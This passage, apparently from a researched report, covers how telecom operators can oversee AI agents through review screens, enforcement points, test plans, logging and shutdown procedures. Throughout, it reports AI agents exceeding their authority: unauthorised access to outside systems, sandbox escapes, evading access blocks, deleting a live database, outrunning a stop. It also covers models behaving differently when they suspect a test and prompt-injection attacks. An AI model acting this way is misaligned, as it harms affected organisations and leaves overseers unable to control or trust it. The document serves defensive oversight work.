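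Good checks also make harmful proposals rare, so reviewers find it hard to stay alert for them. Each of the eight engineers would review 50 proposals a day and see a harmful one about once every 40 working days.

### What studies have measured

The largest measurements come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most of the requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they think harder about a whole piece of work than about one command, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

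Anthropic measured carelessness by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A language model used as an automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

These results also allow a rough test of whether the testers' errors were independent of the automatic check's. The automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers would have refused about 16 of these if they had caught them at the same rate as the rest, but they refused six. Human review therefore raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

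The testers had no stake in the code, so an engineer responsible for a core router would probably do better. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's automatic check is an LLM, so it can't serve as an enforcement point. In the company's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

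People without a software background also let many bad actions through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Those who approved or rejected each action individually let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request.

One likely cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When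 the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

Training in AI may not be enough either. A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave some physicians deliberately flawed advice from ChatGPT on three of six cases. Their average accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received only sound advice, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx.

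Other studies find little or no such effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without it tested experts on tasks that matched their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. This is encouraging for network engineers, although the radiologists were experts too.

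No published study seems to measure how often network engineers approve harmful proposals. In the closest study, *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026), 105 engineers used a chatbot to build and run a large demonstration network. About 85% of the commands issued ran without syntax errors, but a command can run and still be the wrong one. An operator can measure how often its own reviewers approve harmful proposals by adding known bad ones to the queue and setting the commit system to refuse them even if a reviewer approves them. Seeing harmful proposals more often may also help reviewers stay alert.

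### What a reviewer must see

Better information makes review more effective. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were harmful. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
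|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Only 20 people saw each screen, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all.

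The best screen also led people to reject 14.2% of harmless requests. At that rate, reviewers who see 400 proposals a day would wrongly reject about 56 to stop one or two harmful ones. They would probably become less strict once they noticed how rare harmful proposals were, and then miss more of them.

In one of the scenarios, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

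A reviewer of network changes needs the same kind of context. For the agent's plan to move a university's incoming traffic from the link at North to the one at South, the screen could show:

| Item | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The request | "Move the university's incoming traffic to South" | The engineer's ticket, word for word |
| The exact change | One rule added, none removed | A comparison of the live and proposed configurations |
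| The predicted effect | 12 routes announced, as before; load at South rises from 5 to 8 Gbit/s | The network verifier and current traffic measurements |
| The checks | Which ones passed, and which could not run | The validation software |
| The way back | The old configuration returns after ten minutes unless monitoring confirms the new one | The commit system |

None of these items comes from the agent. The agent's own summary is not enough, because an agent that has made a mistake will probably describe the intended change. If it had summarized its first draft, which lacked the final "deny" rule, it would have mentioned the longer path for the university's route but not the missing rule. Text planted in a ticket can also distort a summary.

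Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its automatic check reads, so that the agent can't use them to cause a bad decision. The check was less accurate when its input included those explanations and the output of tools. Human reviewers may still want the agent's reasons, but the approval screen should label them as the agent's and put them below the facts.

A command also doesn't always show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents that work with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of the reports, the approval request did not show users what the command would do to their files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

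The approval must therefore cover the exact change, including the contents of any script or file it loads. The commit system can calculate a hash of the full text and the list of devices, which is a short code that changes if even one character of the input changes. The approver signs the hash. Immediately before applying the change, the commit system calculates the hash again and stops if the two differ. Without this check, an agent could revise a draft after the review to improve it, and the system would apply a version that nobody had seen. The approval should also work only once and expire after, say, an hour.

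### Deutsche Telekom's practice

Deutsche Telekom is extending automation from individual tasks towards the whole network but still requires human approval for critical changes, according to Tomás (2026) in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. Kinney (2026) reports in *The Agentic Network* that Cisco includes human validation among its conditions for trusting autonomous operations.

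Deutsche Telekom already makes some radio changes automatically. Its RAN (radio access network) Guardian agent looks for upcoming public events, checks whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd and makes adjustments if they can't. *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026), a company announcement, reports that the agent triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets in its first month, and that it cut the time needed to manage a major event from hours to about a minute. During the February Carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites in advance and adjusted the five that reached peak load. If each adjustment had waited an hour for approval, it might have come too late to help.

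Such adjustments are usually local and easy to reverse, so they suit limited execution. But according to Geelen's earlier launch announcement, the agent finds events by reading online directories and social media, so outsiders write some of its input. The rating method for the imaginary operator would therefore restrict the agent to proposals. An operator could avoid this restriction by putting conventional software between the part that reads and the part that acts, and letting through only a date, a place and an expected attendance. A false listing could then still waste some capacity, but it could not carry an instruction to the part that acts. Deutsche Telekom says that the agent automatically verifies what it gathers.

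The company is also developing MINDR, a system of agents that covers the core network and the links between sites as well as radio. A mistake in the core or those links can spread much further than one in radio, so it will matter more which changes count as critical.

### Fewer approvals, or stronger ones

*The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, takes the 93% approval rate as a sign that human approval is not working as designed. The evidence largely supports this view for requests to approve single commands. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry. Approval given without thought can be worse than no approval if colleagues rely on it.

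Approval can also delay repairs. If an outage produces 60 proposals at once and two engineers split the reviews, spending six minutes on each, the last proposal waits about three hours.

Both problems shrink if the operator asks for approval less often. It can approve a narrow class of changes once, in advance, and use the enforcement point to keep the agent within the limits. If 320 of the 400 daily proposals fell into such classes, engineers could spend 15 minutes on each of the other 80 and still cut total review time from 40 hours to 20. Some harmful changes in the approved classes would go live, so those classes should contain only changes that are easy to undo.

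The operator should define the classes of change in writing, because engineers will disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who rated 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Sorting actions into classes helps only if the rules for each class settle the decision in advance. Yan had one group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. About 60% of excessive actions went through in this group, compared with 40% for people who decided on each action individually.

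For the imaginary operator, the classes might be:

| Class of change | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Local, and reversible in minutes | Antenna tilt within a set range | Once for the whole class, with a review date |
| Wider effect, but reversible | A new route filter | One engineer for each change, other than the person who proposed it |
| Irreversible | Deleting customer records and their backups | Two people for each change, deciding separately |
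| Forbidden to agents | Changing a subscriber's secret key | None available |

The UK's two-person rule still applies to significant or manual changes to security critical functions, so an operator can't move such a change into the first class to save time.

In the Kiro incident at Amazon, an agent deleted a live environment without a second person's approval, which shows why irreversible changes should require two reviewers. If two reviewers each catch 70% of harmful changes independently, together they miss 9% instead of 30%. A reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved a change may look less closely, so each should decide before seeing the other's answer. They should also check different things. For example, one might examine the deletion itself while the other confirms that nobody still needs the data. A second reviewer doubles the review work, which is practical only if irreversible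 changes are few.

Conventional software should classify each proposed change by examining the change itself, because an agent that could label a deletion as routine would be choosing its own level of approval.

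## Testing whether the separation holds

Access levels, enforcement points and approval rules exist as settings and code, and either can be wrong. An operator can look for mistakes with a test plan in four parts:

1. Remove the model, send each forbidden request directly and confirm that the boundary refuses it.
2. Plant marked false records and credentials, and watch for anyone reading or using them.
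3. Give the agent hostile input and see what it attempts.
4. Repeat the relevant tests after every change of model, tool or permission.

The operator should report the results of direct requests, which test the boundary, separately from the results of hostile input, which mostly tests the model. Otherwise, a broken boundary can go unnoticed for months because the model doesn't try to cross it.

### Sending forbidden requests directly

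A test program uses the agent's credential, on the agent's machine, to make requests that should fail. For example, the radio-tuning agent sets antenna tilt through an enforcement point that runs six checks. Suppose the enforcement point permits tilts of 2 to 8 degrees and changes to at most 20 cells an hour.

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Set cell 4127 to 5 degrees, with an open ticket | Accepted |
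| The same, with an expired credential | Refused |
| Restart cell 4127 | Refused |
| Set a cell outside the agent's area | Refused |
| Set cell 4127 to 8 degrees | Accepted |
| Set cell 4127 to 8.1 degrees | Refused |
| Change a 21st cell within the hour | Refused |
| Use a closed ticket | Refused |
| Use an open ticket while the ticket system is down | Refused |
| Repeat a refused request with a note that lives are at risk | Refused |

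The test needs some permitted requests because an enforcement point that has crashed refuses everything, so it would pass a test made up only of forbidden requests. Each of the six checks can pass or fail, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and 63 of them should end in a refusal. A program can try them all in seconds. It should also send many requests at once, since a counter that works for one request at a time may miscount when 30 arrive together. After each request, the program reads the antenna's actual setting, because software sometimes reports an error after it has already made the change.

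The program should also try to bypass the enforcement point by connecting from the agent's machine to the subscriber database, the login servers, the routers' management addresses and a site on the public internet.

Such a connection test might have prevented the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Attempting one outbound connection before the evaluations began could have revealed the mistake. Anthropic found the incidents afterwards by searching transcripts. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set from runs that also had internet access, which included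 the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

An operator can run the direct requests on a copy of the network first. It can then repeat them on the live network, in case the copy differs, using an invented subscriber and a spare antenna. AI models can help find requests the engineers didn't think of. Over two weeks, staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used a range of models to look for configuration errors in a staging copy of the institute's own platform. The staff found and fixed several real problems.

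### Planting false records and credentials

Fake records and credentials can reveal routes that nobody thought to test. The imaginary mobile operator might add fake subscribers to its customer database and leave fake provisioning keys in the log store and the script folder. The keys grant no access, but the provisioning server raises an alarm if anyone tries one.

Each location gets a different marker, so if the key from the script folder appears in a login attempt, the operator knows which path to close. Software also searches for the markers in the agent's transcripts, its messages to other agents and any data leaving the company. If a marker from a forbidden location appears in a transcript, the agent could read something it shouldn't, which is a fault in the boundary even if the agent did nothing with the information.

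The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. Suppose the operator hides 100 invented subscribers among 10 million real ones. An agent that reads 1,000 records at random has about a 1% chance of reading a false one, and would need to read about 300,000 for a 95% chance. False records are therefore better at detecting bulk copying than single look-ups, which they will usually miss. A summary of a false record may also omit the marker that identifies it.

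The fakes used in these tests have to look real. AISI ran an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. An agent that can do this may also recognise a clumsy fake.

### Running trials with hostile input

In a hostile-input trial, testers add text to the tickets, log messages and letters that an agent reads to try to make the agent do something forbidden. They use a copy of the system with invented customers. They record how often the agent attempts a forbidden action and how often it succeeds. An operator can tolerate some attempts, but any success means the boundary has a fault.

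Some attempts are likely with any model, because attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated both filters and models' trained resistance to prompt injection. Models are getting better at resisting jailbreaks, a related problem in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still leaves about one request in 12 that Astra doesn't refuse.

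Testers should know how the defence works but should not have designed it. They also need time to adapt. If a model helps them, it needs a realistic computing budget, because AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing changes how capable an agent appears. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers should confirm results in the target system's logs.

Some trials should contain no attack. Testers give the agent an ordinary job but withhold something it needs, such as permission to read one site's alarms, and see whether it reports the problem or looks for a way around it. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI warned that capable agents can cause harm by going beyond their authorised scope, even if nobody misuses them.

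The warning followed an incident in AISI's own testing. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its test systems. During a routine cyber evaluation, agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The evaluation allowed access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, agents did this even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

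An operator should therefore run its hostile trials on machines that can reach the model and the test copy but not the live network or the wider internet. It should confirm this with direct connection tests before the first trial.

### What a clean series of trials proves

An agent with *n* clean independent trials may still have a failure rate *p* of about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound, the rate at which a clean series has only a 5% chance:

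(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−*np*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures to expect at that rate in 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

After 300 trials without a failure, the agent could still fail in up to about 1% of cases, or 100 times in 10,000 actions. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials can't show that.

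If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. After fixing the fault, the operator needs 300 new trials to bring the bound back to 1%, because the earlier trials tested the old version.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, they learn mostly about those ten scenarios. For new scenarios, the effective number of trials is closer to ten than to 300, which gives a bound of about 26%.

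Even a correctly calculated bound on the failure rate is optimistic when there is an adversary, because the bound applies only to inputs like those in the trials. Suppose one ordinary ticket in a million contains wording that makes the agent try to leak a record. A series of 300 trials would almost certainly miss it, and it would rarely matter in normal use. But an attacker who discovers the wording can use it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker is close to 100%. Attackers can also succeed without finding such wording if they try repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%.

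A refusal by an enforcement point is stronger evidence than good behaviour by a model. The enforcement point receives requests with a few fixed fields, always gives the same answer in the same circumstances, and runs code that engineers can read. If it refuses 8.1 degrees, and the code shows that it compares the number with 8, it will also refuse 9, 20 and 500. One test, read together with the code, therefore covers a whole class of requests, whereas 300 good responses from a model are only a sample of what it might do.

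The enforcement point may still have bugs, but nobody can persuade it to make an exception. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports a similar argument from Aviv Nahum, who runs the company Above Security, that a system that needs containing should not be responsible for its own containment.

### How often current agents exceed their limits

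To measure how often its models exceed their limits, Anthropic runs them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts the share of scenarios in which the model uses credentials or files from outside it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported in November that the newest model was less prone to do this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rates as 39% for Mythos 5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

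These figures show what models do when a boundary has gaps, so they don't predict how often an agent would exceed its limits in ordinary network work. The fall from 39% is a large improvement, but the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% probably means little, since chance could easily produce it even with 1,000 scenarios per model. An operator could easily miss a 3.1% failure rate in a small trial. With 20 such scenarios, it would have a slightly better than even chance of seeing no failures.

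The low figures are harder to interpret because models sometimes suspect they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

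If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it exceeds its limits more often in real use than the tests show, and nobody knows how much more often. Testing with direct requests avoids this uncertainty because it doesn't involve a model.

### The Zero Energy test

Boundaries made of ordinary software can fail too, and some AI models are now very good at finding the weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

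AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, known as Zero Energy, as Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network followed many recommended practices and had no deliberately planted way in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
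|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April 2026, the best model AISI had tested compromised a smaller, weakly defended network in only three of ten attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 independent runs. The formula for clean trials also applies to successes, and it gives a 95% lower bound of 78% on Astra's success rate under these conditions.

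The test conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company. The models were also told to attack, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would attack a network during ordinary work.

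Still, the result means that a limit isn't secure just because it sits outside the model. If a boundary consists of hundreds of servers, accounts and firewall rules, a capable attacker can look for a mistake in any of them. A small enforcement point with a single route to it leaves far fewer places to look, and having no connection at all leaves none.

Software can also have unknown flaws. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through such a flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. An operator should therefore put a second, different barrier in front of its most important functions. For example, it could encrypt subscriber keys with a key that the database server doesn't hold.

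*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the NCSC has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments in response to the Zero Energy result. Operators can use strong models to test their own boundaries, and the model is a minor expense at about $168 a run. The safeguards on public models may block some of this testing, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a programme that gives vetted organisations access to a version with more permissive safeguards.

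### When to repeat the tests

Each kind of change calls for different tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or new standing instructions | Hostile input, and ordinary jobs with something missing |
| New tool or data source | Direct requests, false credentials, and hostile input through the new source |
| New permission, firewall rule or enforcement software | All direct requests |
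| No change for three months | Everything, with the strongest attacking model available |

A newer model isn't always better at staying within its limits. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software or services that other organisations rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but when working as an agent it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An operator that looked only at the prompt injection scores would miss the low refusal rate.

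Direct requests are quick enough to run every night. Hostile trials take longer. An agent restricted to proposals after a model update should pass these trials before it regains its authority. If a supplier hosts the model, the operator should ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes.

The three-month limit is a judgement, but some limit is needed because attackers' tools improve even when the operator changes nothing. In 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, by mid-2027 attackers could run a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra on their own computers, without a developer's filters.

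### The breach of Australian government websites

Other organisations' agents can also test a boundary without anyone planning it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways "they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation in June 2026.

One of the models was researching public healthcare costs when it reached non-public areas of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the model accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that it reached personal Medicare or patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model had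 also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, and a forensic investigation was still under way in late September.

Smalley and Greig report in The Record that the models also breached websites of Victoria's health department and New South Wales's crime statistics bureau. OpenAI judged that a fourth case, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, seemed consistent with public access.

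Albanese dated the Medicare access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI discovered it in mid-August, while reviewing its training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face breach. It notified the responsible agency through a general email address on 10 September, 84 days after the access, according to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Albanese told the public about the breach two weeks later. OpenAI said it had wanted to investigate and give a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

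OpenAI took about 58 of the 84 days to discover the access and about 26 to report it. Australia now plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). A reporting duty could shorten the reporting delay, but the time to discovery depends on how closely a company monitors its own agents. OpenAI says that it now blocks live internet access in these research environments and that its current monitoring would have detected the activity, but these measures apply only to OpenAI's agents.

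An operator's boundaries must therefore hold against agents run by others. The operator can limit the tools and credentials of its own agents but not those of an outsider's agent, which may do damage even if nobody intends it to. Denying such an agent access a few times may not stop it. The AI Incident Database records that the agent in the Medicare case reportedly got past repeated access blocks.

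The direct tests should therefore also run from the public internet, without credentials, against every website and interface that outsiders can reach. For the imaginary mobile operator, these would include the coverage map, the order-tracking page and the service other companies use to transfer phone numbers. The test program would request internal files and other customers' orders, and keep requesting them after the first refusal. A server for public information should hold only public information, so that no private data is exposed if its access controls fail.

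## Monitoring, shutting off and recovering

A boundary that passes its tests can fail a month later because somebody changed a firewall rule. Between tests, an operator relies on records and alarms to find the failure, and on a rehearsed procedure to shut the agent off and repair the damage.

### What to record

The enforcement point should write an entry for every request an agent makes, including refused ones. For the radio-tuning agent, an entry might contain:

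| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Set the tilt of cell 4127 to 5 degrees |
| Inputs read | Alarm 88213; traffic counters for cell 4127, 14:00 to 15:00 |
| Credential used | Token 6f2c, issued to the radio-tuning agent at 15:02 |
| Decision | Accepted; all six checks passed |
| Result | The antenna reports a tilt of 5 degrees |
| Time and ticket | 15:04:31, ticket 70418 |

The enforcement point has no record of what the model read before making the request, so the gateway the agent reads through has to log that separately, under the same session number.

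The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects telecoms providers to log who logged in, what they did, when, from where and under which ticket. Providers should keep logs for security critical functions for at least 13 months, so that the logs include changes made only once a year. An agent that makes two calls a second produces 172,800 entries a day. At one kilobyte each, 13 months of entries take up about 68 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

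The inputs are harder to keep because they may contain customer data. The log can refer to a bill instead of including it. But investigators looking for a planted instruction need the exact wording of a ticket or letter, so the operator should keep such text in a separate store that few people can read and set an early date for deleting it.

An agent that can alter its own logs can destroy evidence of its mistakes, perhaps just by following a request to free disk space. The machine should therefore send log entries to an append-only store within seconds. The department also wants an alarm whenever logging stops, and a high-priority alert if an ordinary administrator changes what the system logs.

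To make tampering visible, each entry can include a hash calculated from its own text and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

When each log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate them all, so the operator should copy the latest hash every few minutes to a system with different administrators.

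### Signs of a failing boundary

| Signal | Possible causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something uses a planted key | The agent, or a person, has reached a place that should be closed | Suspend the agent automatically |
| A change has no matching approval | A route around the commit system, or a stolen credential | Suspend the agent and reverse the change |
| Enforcement point refuses a series of different requests | Planted text, or an agent looking for another way to finish its job | Suspend the agent if a critical function is involved; otherwise alert an engineer |
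| The agent reads far more than usual | Bulk copying, or a large legitimate job | Slow the reading down and alert an engineer |
| Log entries stop or fall sharply | A fault in the logging, or someone hiding activity | Refuse the agent's requests until logging resumes |

The first two signals rarely have an innocent explanation, so software can act on them without waiting for a person. Refusals need more care, because agents often retry a request that contains a typing error. Ten refusals of the same request are usually caused by a bug, but refused requests for three unrelated functions within a few minutes are more worrying.

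Software should compare the live configurations with the approvals to find unapproved changes. Checking only the commit system's log would miss any change that bypassed that system. The comparison will also find emergency changes made by engineers, who should add a ticket afterwards.

Volume alarms detect sudden copying of a database well but slow copying poorly. If a billing agent looks up about 300 customers a day and the alarm is set at 420, someone could use the agent to copy 100 extra records a day without triggering it. After a year, they would have 36,500 records.

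### The order of shutdown

1. **Revoke the credentials.** The identity system cancels the agent's keys and tokens, and the enforcement point refuses its identity. This comes first because it affects every copy of the agent, wherever it is running.
2. **Block the network paths.** Some systems check a credential only when a connection opens, so an existing database session can outlast the login that started it.
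3. **Stop the process.** If possible, engineers should freeze it and save its memory first, so that investigators can see what the model had read.
4. **Look for anything still running or waiting.** This includes scheduled jobs, sub-agents, queued requests, approved proposals that the commit system hasn't applied yet, and any accounts or keys the agent created.

Stopping the process alone is not enough. If an engineer kills the diagnosis agent at 02:00, the orchestrator, which keeps programs running, starts a new copy. A clean-up job that the agent scheduled for 03:00 is also still waiting on another machine. If the engineer had revoked the agent's credentials first, the new copy could not log in, and neither could the job if it used the same credentials. A sub-agent with its own identity would still keep running, so the fourth step is also necessary. Engineers can use the session numbers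 in the log to find which sub-agents the agent called.

One command should carry out the first three steps, and any engineer on duty should be allowed to use it without asking. The command has to work even when the main network is down. A shutdown can interrupt a job halfway. Routers with a timed commit restore their old settings automatically, but other multi-step jobs need their own way to return to a safe state.

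### What an agent can do in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. An agent making two calls a second could complete 70 calls in that time.

OpenAI's system refuses a stopped job's next request for model output, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. A cache in the authorisation step delays this refusal, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

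The figure applies to OpenAI's own research workloads, so an operator would have to measure its own. It also covers only the time after the decision to intervene, and reaching that decision can take much longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. An alert fired about 12 minutes after an agent first got a query out to the internet, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An agent making two calls a second could make 18,000 calls in that time.

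The harm from 70 calls depends on what each call can do. A radio-tuning agent with a limit of 20 cells an hour can change at most 20 cells. A billing agent exposes 70 customers if its tool returns one customer per call, and 70,000 if it returns 1,000. Tightening these limits is usually easier than making the shutdown a few seconds faster.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental companies use to run their businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the live system. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that a single command, sent with an API token that had full permissions, removed the database and its volume-level backups (copies of the storage volume that holds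 the data).

According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, and the API of its cloud provider, Railway, then erased the backups. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both the agent and Railway.

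Railway first indicated that it could not recover the database or the backups. But within days it restored the data and broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. The OECD's entry mentions significant data loss, which may describe the situation before this recovery.

A halt that took 35 seconds would have come 26 seconds too late to stop the deletion at PocketOS. A delay on deletion is a better safeguard, provided the agent can't shorten it. PocketOS also needed a backup that the token couldn't delete, because without one its recovery depended on what its provider could salvage.

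### Backups and emergency access

UK regulations require telecoms providers to keep an online copy of the information they need to run the network and, as far as is proportionate, an offline copy that signals from the network can't reach. Both must be in the UK. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepts cloud storage as offline if it is separate from the network and refuses connections when not in use. The machines that make the backups should have valid credentials only during backups, and should be able to add copies but not change old ones. An agent should never have credentials for this storage.

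These rules are meant to get the network running again, and the department says they don't require providers to replace all lost user data. An operator therefore needs a separate backup plan for customer records.

Operators also need to keep backups for longer than an agent's errors might go unnoticed. If an agent corrupts a few billing records a day and nobody notices for three weeks, an operator that keeps backups for only 14 days has no clean copy left. OpenAI took about two months to discover its models' access to Australian government websites, so monthly copies are worth keeping as well as daily ones. To recover, engineers restore the last clean copy and use the audit record to reapply all later changes except the agent's. A backup that nobody has restored may not work, so they should practise this on a spare system and time it.

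None of this helps if engineers can't reach the equipment, as happened at Rogers. Emergency access should use separate links that no agent can reach, for example through another company's mobile network to a port on each main router. Engineers also need logins that work when the central login server is down, phones on a rival network, and an offline copy of the instructions.

The operator should reconnect the agent last, after service is restored. The agent can start with filtered read access and regain its other permissions after the operator has found the cause and repeated the tests.

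### The cost of switching an agent off

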